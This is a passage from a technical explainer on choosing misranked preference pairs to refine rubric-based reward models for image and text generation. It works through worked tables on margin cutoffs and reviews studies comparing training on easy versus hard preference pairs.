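The absolute margin is the margin without its sign. Its 30th percentile is the value that 30% of absolute margins fall below, and the 0.7 quantile of reward is the value that 70% of rewards fall below.

An error's type is a useful first guess at its cause. One example from Sun and colleagues fits the usual reading of a large margin. A user asked for help polishing a personal statement, and the rubrics gave a higher score to a neat list of suggestions than to an answer that contained the revised text. The margin was −1, and the bank had no rubric for whether an answer did the task.

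Small margins can be misleading because large differences sometimes cancel out. In the same example, a gain of 0.6 on requested objects and a loss of 0.8 on sharp detail left a margin of only −0.2. The images differed greatly on both rubrics, but the differences were weighted badly. A selector can catch these cases by also summing the absolute values of the contributions. The sum here is 1.4, whereas it would be close to 0.2 for a pair with the same margin that the judge scores similarly on every rubric.

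Some errors don't come from a missing criterion, so another rubric would be unlikely to fix them. Sun and colleagues examined the 42 RubricBench pairs that were misjudged under both their method and the human-written rubrics. They attributed 18 to personal taste and 19 to checks the judge couldn't do reliably, such as whether an answer began with a verb. The other five probably had wrong labels.

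### Ten pairs sorted by hand

Suppose a rubric reward misranks these ten pairs. Its weights sum to 10, so scores run from 0 to 10. A margin is small if its absolute value is below 0.37, the 30th percentile of the ten absolute margins. A score is high if it is above 7.0, the 70th percentile of all the training images' scores.

| Pair | Preferred image | Rejected image | Margin | Size | Both scores high? |
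|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 | 8.0 | −0.1 | Small | Yes |
| B | 4.1 | 4.3 | −0.2 | Small | No |
| C | 5.6 | 5.9 | −0.3 | Small | No |
| D | 8.2 | 8.6 | −0.4 | Large | Yes |
| E | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Large | No |
| F | 6.1 | 6.8 | −0.7 | Large | No |
| G | 7.4 | 8.3 | −0.9 | Large | Yes |
| H | 4.8 | 6.2 | −1.4 | Large | No |
| I | 2.7 | 4.9 | −2.2 | Large | No |
| J | 5.2 | 8.8 | −3.6 | Large | No |

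In a misranked pair, the preferred image has the lower score, so if that score is high, both are. Pair J doesn't qualify because its preferred image's score isn't high, even though its rejected image has the highest score in the table.

Kao and colleagues describe each pair as belonging to exactly one type, but A, D and G each fit two. Every error has either a small or a large margin, so if the selector checks for both before it checks for high rewards, the high-reward type will always be empty. The selector could check for high rewards first, which puts A, D and G in the high-reward type, or check for small margins first, which leaves A in the small-margin type. It could also let a pair belong to two types, which would give A, D and G an extra chance of selection.

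This choice affects when the loop can use a pair. The published schedule samples no high-reward errors in the first three rounds, so if the selector checks for high rewards first, the loop can't use A, D and G until after the third round.

The published description also doesn't state which pairs the 30th percentile is taken over. The table uses only the misranked pairs, but the selector could use all 256 training pairs. Correctly ranked pairs often have larger margins, so the cutoff would probably be higher. If it were 0.8, D, E and F would become small-margin errors too. The table below shows how many of the ten pairs end up in each type under four versions of the rule:

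| First check | Percentile taken over | Small | Large | High-reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Misranked pairs | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| High reward | All pairs | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Small margin | Misranked pairs | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Small margin | All pairs | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The same scores can give from two to six small-margin errors. The reward quantile is ambiguous in the same way. If it covered only the 20 images in the misranked pairs, the cutoff would rise from 7.0 to 7.55, and G would no longer count as a high-reward error.

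The label "large" also overstates some of these errors. With the cutoff at 0.37, D and J both count as large-margin errors, although the reward gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 against the human choice in D and about 37 to 1 in J. Taking the percentile over all pairs keeps D out of the large-margin type and lets the share of small errors change as the reward improves. If the percentile is taken over misranked pairs alone, about 30% of the errors always count as small.

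### Why errors between good outputs matter

The high-reward type draws on work with text rewards. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward's mistakes among the best outputs cause most of the harm in reinforcement learning. Such training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is small, outputs with rewards near the top gain far more probability than the rest.

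To see what errors cost, Zhang and colleagues suppose that the true quality of the original outputs is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward has the same spread but may put outputs in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of an output with reward u, the trained generator's average quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β (e^(1/β) − 1)).

In this setup, the distance from the original generator depends only on β, so two rewards with the same β can be compared fairly. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of rewards receives 63% of the trained generator's probability, and the formula gives these results:

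| Order given by the reward | Average true quality after training |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 |
| Worst half reversed | 0.898 |
| Best tenth reversed | 0.890 |
| Best half reversed | 0.595 |

The original generator averages 0.5. Reversing the entire worst half barely reduces the gain from training, while reversing the best half removes most of it. Mistakes confined to the best tenth reduce the gain only a little at this β, because the trained generator still samples mainly from good outputs. This is a reason to focus on ranking a fairly broad upper range correctly. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking about the top 40% correctly is enough for near-optimal results.

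They then tested the idea with rubrics written separately for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial set from the prompt alone and refined it after seeing pairs of answers. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from 16 leading models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against each reward and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a stronger model of the same size. They also checked how often each reward agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones.

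| Pairs used to refine the rubrics | Win rate on health prompts | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| 1 good pair | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| 1 great pair | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because only the source of the answers differs. The great pair gives a win rate 4.1 points higher and improves agreement mainly on strong answers. The ordering is the same on general and financial prompts. In longer training runs on health and finance, win rates for the less refined rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly, while those for rubrics from several diverse pairs stayed high for much longer.

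Agreement on strong answers can't fully explain the differences in win rate, because the last row has slightly lower agreement than the row above it but a higher win rate. The percentages are low partly because Zhang and colleagues count ties as wrong.

In one example, a finer criterion broke a tie between two answers that both correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes and scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubrics included one for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

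These experiments show that comparing strong outputs leads to better criteria, but they don't directly test high-reward errors as Kao and colleagues define them. Zhang and colleagues refine the rubrics on the top-scoring answers without human labels, so they don't know whether the current rubrics misrank the pair.

Other work suggests looking closely at the top scores. Best-of-N selection generates N outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. With 64 outputs, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores almost half the time. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that correct answers have higher rewards on average, but incorrect answers' rewards often vary more, so wrong answers can take many of the top scores. How often this causes trouble is less certain. On real data, Gui and colleagues found few cases in which drawing more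 outputs made the results worse, and all of them involved code.

Some high-reward errors may not be meaningful errors. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) argues that reward models often give different scores to equally good responses. Pair A, with scores of 7.9 and 8.0, could easily be two excellent images with a nearly arbitrary label. Asking for a finer criterion would then only add noise, so a second human label is especially useful for high-reward errors with small margins.

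Whether an error does harm also depends on the generator being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which outputs become more likely during training. An output that scores below the generator's average reward usually becomes less likely, so misranking it tends to do little harm. An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that the generator would otherwise settle on.

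This suggests that a selector meant to prevent reward hacking should check the rejected image's score as well as whether both scores are high. The published types don't include this check. Suppose the generator's average reward is 6.0 on all ten prompts. The rejected images in B, C, E and I score below that, so those errors are probably harmless for this generator, even though I has the second-largest margin. J is much more worrying because training would push the generator towards images like the rejected one, which scores 8.8. Yet J isn't a high-reward error, because its preferred image scores only 5.2.

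Shang and colleagues built a version of accuracy that ignores harmless errors. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each, and the new measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did. However, its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4, so discarding errors on this basis alone would be risky. Using the measure to decide which errors to diagnose first is safer.

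### Percentiles and fixed cutoffs

Percentiles are safer than fixed cutoffs because the scale of a reward can change. A rubric reward's maximum score is the sum of its weights, which ranges from about 9.8 to 14.4 across the four rubric sets published by Kao and colleagues. A cutoff of 0.5 would be about 5% of the full range for the set with the smallest sum and 3.5% for the set with the largest. The scale can also drift within a run, since every round adds rubrics and refits the weights.

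Sun and colleagues use a fixed cutoff of 0.2, and their results show this drift. The average margin on their training pairs went from 0.427 to 0.293 and back to 0.429 over the three rounds, so the cutoff was less than half the average margin in the first round and more than two thirds of it in the second. Some of that change came from harder pairs the method had added, but with a fixed cutoff, the method can't separate harder data from a change of scale.

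Doubling every weight doubles every score and margin, so percentiles sort the pairs exactly as before. Sorting by reward quantile also gives the same result under any change that keeps the scores in the same order, a property that Gui and colleagues use in their audit. Margin percentiles can shift under such a change. For example, scores of 1 and 2 differ by more than scores of 5 and 5.5, but squaring all four reverses this, because the differences become 3 and 5.25. Changing how the reward combines its rubrics will therefore probably change the type of some pairs, even if the ranking of the images stays the same.

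Percentiles also don't show overall progress. If every margin shrinks by half, each type still contains the same number of pairs, even though the reward model has become less confident in its errors. It helps to record the raw margins and the sum of the weights alongside the types.

Reward quantiles have another weakness when they are computed across images from different prompts. In the rubric loop, a short, simple prompt probably gets more automatic passes on rubrics that don't apply to it, which raises the scores of both its images. The high-reward type could then consist largely of images from easy prompts instead of excellent images. Ranking each image only against others for the same prompt would solve this, but a preference pair has only two images, so the developer would have to generate and score more.

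## Why sampling failures uniformly is inefficient, and when hard pairs do harm

The simplest selector would list the misranked pairs and draw 16 at random. Kao and colleagues instead sort the errors by type. There are three arguments for a selective approach like this: a random draw mostly repeats the most common cause of error, some pairs affect the reward model more than others during training, and some carry more information about its weights. But these arguments don't all support choosing the same pairs, and several studies have found that models trained on easy pairs do better than models trained on hard ones.

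### Missing the rarer causes

Suppose 60% of the failures occur because the reward model gives too much weight to sharp detail, and 5% come from miscounted objects. A uniform draw of 16 pairs contains nearly ten sharp-detail failures on average, most of them redundant. The chance that it contains no miscounting failures is 0.95^16, or 44%.

A missed cause can still turn up later, because its errors stay on the list. The chance of missing the miscounting errors two rounds in a row is 19%, and the chance of missing them nine rounds in a row is well below 1%. Delay matters more in a loop that peaks early. The best rubrics for the HPSv3 data came from round 3, so only the first two selections could have contributed to them.

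Sampling by error type reduces this risk only if the type is correlated with the cause. Suppose high-reward errors make up 20% of the failures and include all the miscounted pairs. If miscounting accounts for a quarter of that type, drawing 8 of the 16 pairs from it cuts the chance of getting no miscounted pairs from 44% to about 0.75^8, or 10%. If the miscounted pairs are spread evenly over the types, the chance stays at 44% however the sample is divided among them. A developer who mainly wants coverage could group the failures by which rubrics pushed the margin the wrong way, and sample from each group.

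### How hard each pair pulls

A pair affects the scores in proportion to the size of the Bradley-Terry loss's slope, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the human choice. This is about 0.95 at a margin of −3, 0.55 at −0.2 and 0.05 at +3, so a confident error affects a training step about 20 times as strongly as an equally confident success.

Gradient weight is a good reason to sample failures instead of random pairs, but it is much less useful for choosing among failures. Every misranked pair has a weight between 0.5 and 1, so weight alone can't justify sampling one error more than twice as often as another.

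A developer who is training a network should also avoid counting the pull twice. The ordinary loss already weights each pair by its pull, so also sampling pairs in proportion to their pull raises the advantage of a pair at −3 over one at −0.2 from a factor of 1.7 to 3.0.

### When a new rubric earns a weight

In the rubric loop, the same pull decides whether the regression accepts a new rubric. Take the best fit without rubric j, and give that rubric a small positive weight ε. The L1 penalty rises by λε. The margin of pair i changes by ε zᵢ Δsᵢⱼ, so its loss falls by about (1 − pᵢ) times that amount. The objective as a whole changes by

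ε (λ − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) zᵢ Δsᵢⱼ).

The change helps only if the sum exceeds λ, which is the test the loop applies to new rubrics. Because the objective is convex, a larger weight won't help if a small one doesn't. If the sum is below −λ, the weight is negative and the loop discards the rubric.

Confident errors count most in this sum. The table takes a rubric that scores the preferred image 0.6 higher, with λ = 1 as in the published settings, and shows how many such pairs it needs if no others pull the opposite way:

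| Current margin | Pull, 1 − p | Contribution | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 4 |
| +0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 4 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 36 |

The test also limits what better coverage can achieve. If the reward misranks 64 training pairs, a cause behind 5% of the failures affects about three of them. Three confident errors are enough to admit a rubric for that cause. If each has a margin of only −0.2, however, their contributions add up to 0.99, which is just too small to admit it. The loop could therefore find a rare problem, describe it correctly and still give the rubric no weight. More training pairs would help, because the sum grows with the number of pairs while λ stays the same.

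By the same arithmetic, two confident errors with wrong labels can support a false rubric, and each confidently correct pair that contradicts it subtracts only 0.03. Irrelevant rubrics can also be admitted by chance. Suppose a rubric has no bearing on people's choices, its scores typically differ by 0.3 within a pair, and the typical pull is 0.4. Over 256 pairs, its sum varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.9, so it exceeds 1 about 30% of the time. If the scores typically differ by only 0.1, this happens about 6% of the time. The cap of 20 rubrics removes some of the rubrics admitted by chance, but a developer who expects many bad labels should try a larger λ.

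### Curvature and near-ties

A different reason to prioritize near-ties is that the slope of the loss changes fastest when the margin is near zero. This rate of change, or curvature, is p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 at a margin of −0.2 and 0.05 at −3. Where the curvature is high, moving the weights away from their best values quickly raises the loss, so the data determine those values more precisely. Statisticians call this curvature Fisher information. By this measure, a near-tie provides about five times as much information as a confident error.

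The comparison assumes that the outputs in both pairs differ by similar amounts on the individual rubrics. The earlier pair with large but opposite differences on objects and sharp detail had a margin of only −0.2, but it provides a lot of information about how those two weights should compare. A selector that uses only the margin would treat it the same as a pair with a margin of −0.2 and nearly equal scores on every rubric, which would provide almost none.

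### MARS

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, use the curvature argument to decide which text pairs to paraphrase. At each training epoch, their method computes the margin Δᵢ of every pair and assigns it a share of a fixed paraphrasing budget:

qᵢ = e^(−τ|Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ e^(−τ|Δⱼ|).

The setting τ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the method favours small margins. At τ = 1, a pair with a margin of −0.2 gets about 16 times the share of a pair with a margin of −3. Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, a confident error gets the same share as an equally confident success.

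A small language model then paraphrases the preferred and rejected answers, and the method pairs every version of one with every version of the other. With n paraphrases of each answer, a pair produces (n + 1)² − 1 new pairs, or 3 for n = 1 and 24 for n = 4. Going from one paraphrase to four therefore produces eight times as many new pairs, so near-ties dominate the training data more than the formula suggests. Each new pair keeps the original label. The reward model trains on the enlarged set, and the next epoch starts from there.

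Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of features. It rests on two assumptions:

- Every human-labelled pair has an absolute margin of at least γ, and every added pair has one of at most g, where g is smaller than γ.
- The added pairs are diverse enough. In every direction of feature space, their average squared difference is at least β times that of the human-labelled pairs.

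Write c(m) for the value of p(1 − p) at margin m, and α for the human-labelled share of the combined data. The theorem states that the average curvature of the combined data, in every direction, is at least α + (1 − α)G times that of the human-labelled pairs, where

G = β c(g) / c(γ).

The theorem therefore guarantees an increase whenever G is above 1. Curvature falls as the absolute margin grows, so each added pair has a curvature factor of at least c(g) and each human-labelled pair has one of at most c(γ). The factor β allows for differences in the features.

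Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about margins is a simplification, because their method looks for low-margin pairs in the human-labelled data itself. The two assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. The current weights give one direction in feature space, and the difference between two answers along it is their margin. The average squared margin is at most g² for the added pairs and at least γ² for the others, so β can't be larger than (g/γ)². If the added pairs have margins of up to 1, G can exceed 1 only if every human-labelled pair has a margin above about 4.7, a condition few real datasets are likely to meet.

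Near-ties can still help show how large the weights should be relative to one another, which affects the ranking. They provide little information about the overall scale of the scores, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number barely changes a margin near zero, but that scale doesn't affect the ranking.

The experiments give MARS modest support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first divided 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers, into five groups by absolute margin. The low-margin groups had higher average curvature factors, which follows from the formula. They also had more information in the direction where the data were least informative, which is better evidence because the formula doesn't guarantee it.

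The researchers then trained small reward models on three datasets and used them to train two language models with about a billion parameters each. They used a 3-billion-parameter judge to compare the results with those from two alternatives, uniform augmentation and West-of-N. Uniform augmentation spreads the paraphrases evenly over all pairs. West-of-N creates new pairs from the best and worst of several sampled answers, so it favours large margins.

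| Language model | Preference data | MARS win rate against uniform augmentation | MARS win rate against West-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | HH-RLHF | 51% | 52% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 58% | 54% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | UltraFeedback | 51% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | HH-RLHF | 52% | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | UltraFeedback | 52% | 54% |

MARS wins every comparison, and the reward models trained with it are the most accurate on all three datasets. But five of the six win rates against uniform augmentation are between 51% and 53%, and a win rate of 52% is two standard errors above 50% only with about 2,500 individual judgments. The uniform baseline also includes all the pairs the model already ranks well, so these results can't show whether near-ties are better than a uniform sample of failures.

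### The disagreement over confident errors

The arguments from pull and curvature agree that confident successes have little to offer. They disagree about confident errors:

| Margin | Pull, 1 − p | Curvature, p(1 − p) | MARS share relative to an exact tie, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| +0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

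The reason is that curvature doesn't depend on the label. Suppose a model gives odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of one output, and nobody has yet labelled the pair. If those odds are right, the label will agree with the model 95% of the time and pull with a strength of only 0.05. The other 5% of the time, it will disagree and pull with a strength of 0.95. The average squared pull is

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² ≈ 0.05,

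which is p(1 − p) again. Curvature is therefore a sensible guide to which unlabelled pairs to send to annotators. A selector that mines misranked pairs already has the labels, and it knows which ones contradict the model.

Favouring confident errors because they produce large gradients makes sense only if their labels are right. The curvature argument instead assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly right, in which case some confident errors reflect ordinary disagreement between people. If the model is missing an important criterion, its probabilities are wrong, and its confident errors are the best evidence of what is missing.

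A developer can check which situation applies by counting errors on held-out pairs. Among 200 pairs with absolute margins near 3, a model with accurate probabilities should misrank 9 or 10. If it misranks 30, about 20 of those errors need another explanation, such as a missing criterion or bad labels, and are worth examining. If it misranks 10, diagnosing those errors will probably produce rubrics that explain noise.

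### Evidence for easier pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for training on pairs with large margins. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so the loss treats a pair that would split people 55 to 45 the same as one that would split them 95 to 5. They calculate the squared difference between the loss from a single label and the loss from the true split, and conclude that it is smaller when preferences are strong and similar in strength across the data.

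Their formula multiplies an average over people's preferences by an average over margins, which treats the two as unrelated even though they estimate the preferences from the margins. For a pair whose label matches the majority, the difference in loss is (1 − p) times the margin. This is zero for an exact tie, greatest at a margin of about 1.3, and small for large margins, so near-ties are not the worst pairs by this measure.

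The argument works better for the gradient than for the loss. If the model already matches the true split in people's preferences, the gradients from many annotators' labels would cancel out, but a single label still pushes the model one way. The variance of the gradient with respect to the reward difference is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person prefers the first response. MARS uses the same quantity to measure information, so near-ties are both the most informative pairs and the noisiest. With many pairs and a simple model, the noise averages out and the information remains, but a large network that memorizes individual labels can learn the noise.

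Lin and colleagues tested their idea on about 120,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They trained a reward model on all of them, ranked the pairs by absolute margin, and trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%. They used each one to train a language model, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the preferred answers in 512 test pairs. The table gives the best win rate for each way of choosing the data:

| Base model | All pairs | Random sample | Largest margins | Share kept by margin |
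|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Choosing the best share after seeing the test results makes both kinds of sample look better than they are, but the large-margin sample still beats the random one by 6 to 9 points. Surprisingly, the reward models' ranking accuracy was similar throughout, but their scores were further apart, which may have given reinforcement learning a clearer signal.

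GPT-4 relabelled 512 training pairs 12 times each. It agreed with the original labels less than half the time for near-ties (the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins), compared with 83% for the fifth with the largest. When Lin and colleagues trained reward models on the pairs with the smallest margins first, the models' accuracy fell below 50%. However, Lin and colleagues filter pairs by absolute margin, which keeps any confident errors that remain. These results are evidence against training on near-ties, but provide little evidence about confident errors.

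Bad labels can't be the whole explanation. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assume access to an oracle, a reward model they treat as the true measure of quality. They call a pair easy if the oracle gives its outputs very different scores. Easier pairs consistently gave better results for reward models and for two ways of training language models, particularly with smaller base models. The easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute. The advantage remained when they added noise to the reward estimates.

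A similar result holds for images. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images for each prompt, which form six possible pairs, and scored them with a reward model called ImageReward. They trained the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training on the pair with the largest score difference gave the fastest improvement and the best final result, training on the pair with the smallest gave the worst, and using all six fell in between. In their example, the images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. The best image is clearly better than the second, but the 0.02 difference between the last two may be noise, and DPO treats both comparisons as equally certain.

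The most direct challenge to mining misranked pairs comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). A language model trained with DPO has an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely an output has become than under the original model. Gao and colleagues split the preference data in half, train a model on each half, and measure its loss on the other, so that no model scores pairs it was trained on. They do this three times and average the results. Pairs with a high loss are those that the models' implicit rewards misrank or barely rank correctly.

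Including these difficult pairs worsened results across four language models and two datasets, lowering the win rate by 9.4% overall on the larger dataset. Training on only the easiest half of that dataset, in order from easy to difficult, raised the length-adjusted win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 15.1% to 27.1% and that of a Llama 3 8B model from 18.2% to 24.9%. In separate tests, most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs rather than from the order.

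Gao and colleagues attribute the harm to limited model capacity. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on a smaller dataset, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The 3-billion-parameter model's performance peaked after the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model's after the easiest 81%. They also reversed the labels on the hardest 40% and saw no improvement, which they take as a sign that bad labels aren't the main cause.

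That test can't rule out label noise. If 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong. If the pairs were so close that their labels were almost arbitrary, reversing them would make no difference. The harm was also greater on the dataset with known labelling errors. Limited capacity probably explains part of the result, since larger models did best with a larger share of the data, but close pairs and bad labels could well explain the rest.

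### Evidence for harder pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They use an existing DPO-trained model to compute each output's implicit reward, and subtract the rejected output's reward from the preferred output's to get the gap for each pair. They train other models on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

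Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that pairs with gaps near zero affect training most. This holds only among correctly ranked pairs, since the effect keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative. Their argument excludes negative gaps because such gaps reverse the stated preference. But their selector ranks pairs by signed gap, so it picks the most confidently misranked pairs first.

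The table shows the accuracy of their reward models on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs:

| Training data | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% |

Pairs with small gaps gave higher average scores than the random sample on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, and came close to the full data. But on Skywork they did much worse than the full data on reasoning questions, where accuracy was 61.4% with the selected pairs, 63.4% with the random ones and 83.5% with all of them. The selected answers tended to be longer, but choosing pairs by length alone gave only 73.0%, so length doesn't account for the whole advantage.

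The pairs with the most negative gaps may not be the useful ones. Accuracy was 62.8% with the lowest 5% of SHP, rose to 70.6% with 10% and 71.1% with 15%, then fell back towards 70%. The lowest 5% contains the largest errors, and bad labels on many of them could explain the low accuracy. But part of the increase from 5% to 10% must come from having twice as much data, and Qi and colleagues don't report results for a random 5% sample, which would separate the two effects.

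Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, favour pairs that a separate reward model finds easy to tell apart but the language model in training does not. Their basic score is the reward model's margin minus the language model's implicit margin. They prove that, in an idealized setting with exact preferences, always training on the pairs furthest from their targets takes less than half as many steps as uniform sampling.

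On real data, the basic score could overvalue mislabeled pairs. In one pair, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2, while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. The pair scored 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the average. Huang and colleagues replaced both margins with their absolute values, which reduced the score to 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. GPT-4 agreed with the labels of pairs chosen by the revised score far more often.

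The revised score picks pairs that have a clear preference but leave the language model unsure. Choosing 40% of the data with this score beat choosing 40% at random by 2.5 and 6.2 points for two language models on one benchmark, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on another. But the score skips any pair that the language model gets confidently wrong, even when the label is correct.

Other work favours hard examples where the right answer is clearer. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a ranked list of answers and concentrates on rejected ones that score close to the best. It widened the margin between the best answer and its closest competitor by an average of 89% over other methods, while answer quality stayed about the same. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) studies tasks such as school mathematics and defines difficulty by how often the original model fails. Training on the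 hardest 10% gave the largest gains, up to 47%. The reinforcement learning method compares several answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong, and hard questions kept producing a mixture for longer. These tasks don't involve choosing between two acceptable answers, so the result doesn't carry over to preference pairs with doubtful labels.

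### How much of the conflict is real

Much of the disagreement comes from studies that use "hard" for different things:

| Study | What makes a pair hard | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | An oracle's scores are close | Easy pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | ImageReward's scores are close | Easy pairs |
| Lin and colleagues | Scores are close in a model trained on the same pairs | Easy pairs |
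| Gao and colleagues | Models trained on other pairs have a high loss | Easy pairs |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The current reward model's scores are close | Hard pairs |
| Qi and colleagues | An outside model has a small or negative margin | Hard pairs |
| Huang and colleagues | The model in training is unsure of a clear preference | Hard pairs |

The oracle study is about close pairs, so it doesn't count against using pairs with an obvious difference that the current model gets wrong. Such pairs are easy for the oracle but hard for the model. Huang and colleagues' results support using clear preferences that the model hasn't yet learned, so the two studies are compatible.

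Gao and colleagues remove pairs with a high DPO loss, while Qi and colleagues keep pairs with a small or negative implicit margin. These two measures are equivalent, so the methods treat the same kind of pair in opposite ways. However, they measure difficulty with different models. Gao and colleagues train theirs on other pairs from the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues use an outside model with much more preference training. A pair with a high loss under the weaker model may be too hard for it to learn from that data, whereas a pair that still has a small margin under a strong model may involve a subtle but real distinction.

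The amount of data could also matter. Qi and colleagues' method, using 10% of the data, does better on all four datasets than a version of Gao and colleagues' method limited to the same share. But Gao and colleagues keep at least half the data, and they found that keeping too little leaves only the simplest examples. The easiest tenth may teach a model very little, even if removing the hardest third helps. No study here varies the measuring model, the amount of data and the quality of the labels separately, so the cause of this conflict remains uncertain.

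Label noise affects all of these results. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that noisy preferences are hard for reward models to fit and cause sharp swings during training. A language model did worse when its reward model learned from the full, noisy data than when the reward model learned only from a clean subset. *Less is More* (2025) describes how reversed labels also shrink the parameters a model learns. If 16% of labels are reversed at random, even a pair on which everyone truly agrees should get a probability of only 0.84, a margin of about 1.7. Such a model has smaller margins everywhere, so a fixed cutoff would count more of its pairs as hard.

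### Training on errors or diagnosing them

All the evidence for choosing easier pairs comes from training on the selected pairs, and a bad label does more damage in training than in diagnosis. Suppose a share b of the selected errors have wrong labels. The correct labels pull the model in the right direction and the wrong ones pull it back, so the net pull is proportional to 1 − 2b. Extra training on these pairs stops helping when half the labels are wrong, and does harm beyond that. In the relabelling experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels on the 500 pairs with the lowest average margins. If GPT-4 was right, concentrating training on those pairs would have made the reward model worse.

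The regression in the rubric loop uses all 256 pairs in every round, so selecting a pair doesn't increase its influence on the weights. The selector only decides which 16 pairs Gemini examines. A selected pair with a bad label wastes one of those places, plus the judge calls for any rubric derived from it. With 30% bad labels, about 11 of the 16 places still go to real errors. Some false rubrics will pass the regression by chance, but the loop keeps a set of rubrics only if it improves accuracy on the validation pairs. The rubric loop can therefore tolerate many more doubtful errors than a method that trains a network on them.

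Limited capacity can prevent a network from learning from a difficult pair, or a judge from checking the rubric written for it. A larger model should be able to use harder pairs.

Close pairs are also poor material for diagnosis. The best errors to diagnose are those where people would clearly prefer one image but the reward misranks the pair. The rubric loop's initial choice of 256 pairs already tends to favor such errors. A team that collects its own labels could also record how strongly annotators prefer each output, and prioritize errors where annotators agree and the preference is strong.

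## Changing the sampling ratios from round to round

The errors most worth diagnosing can change as the rubrics improve. Kao and colleagues intend their selector to emphasize large-margin errors in early rounds, because a reward that scores the image people rejected much higher than the one they preferred is probably missing an important criterion. In later rounds, they want it to focus on high-reward errors, which should lead to finer criteria for separating good images.

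This order is reasonable because a missing criterion can cause errors of every size. Adding it early may also correct pairs with small margins, leaving Gemini fewer to explain one by one. Starting with fine distinctions risks writing detailed rubrics for pairs that a broader rubric would have fixed. But the published ratios don't give large-margin errors priority at the start, and the loop barely uses the ratios set for its last phase.

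### The published ratios

The selector takes 16 pairs a round, in these proportions:

| Rounds | Small-margin | Large-margin | High-reward | Pairs out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 9.6, 6.4 and 0 |
| From round 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8, 4.8 and 3.2 |
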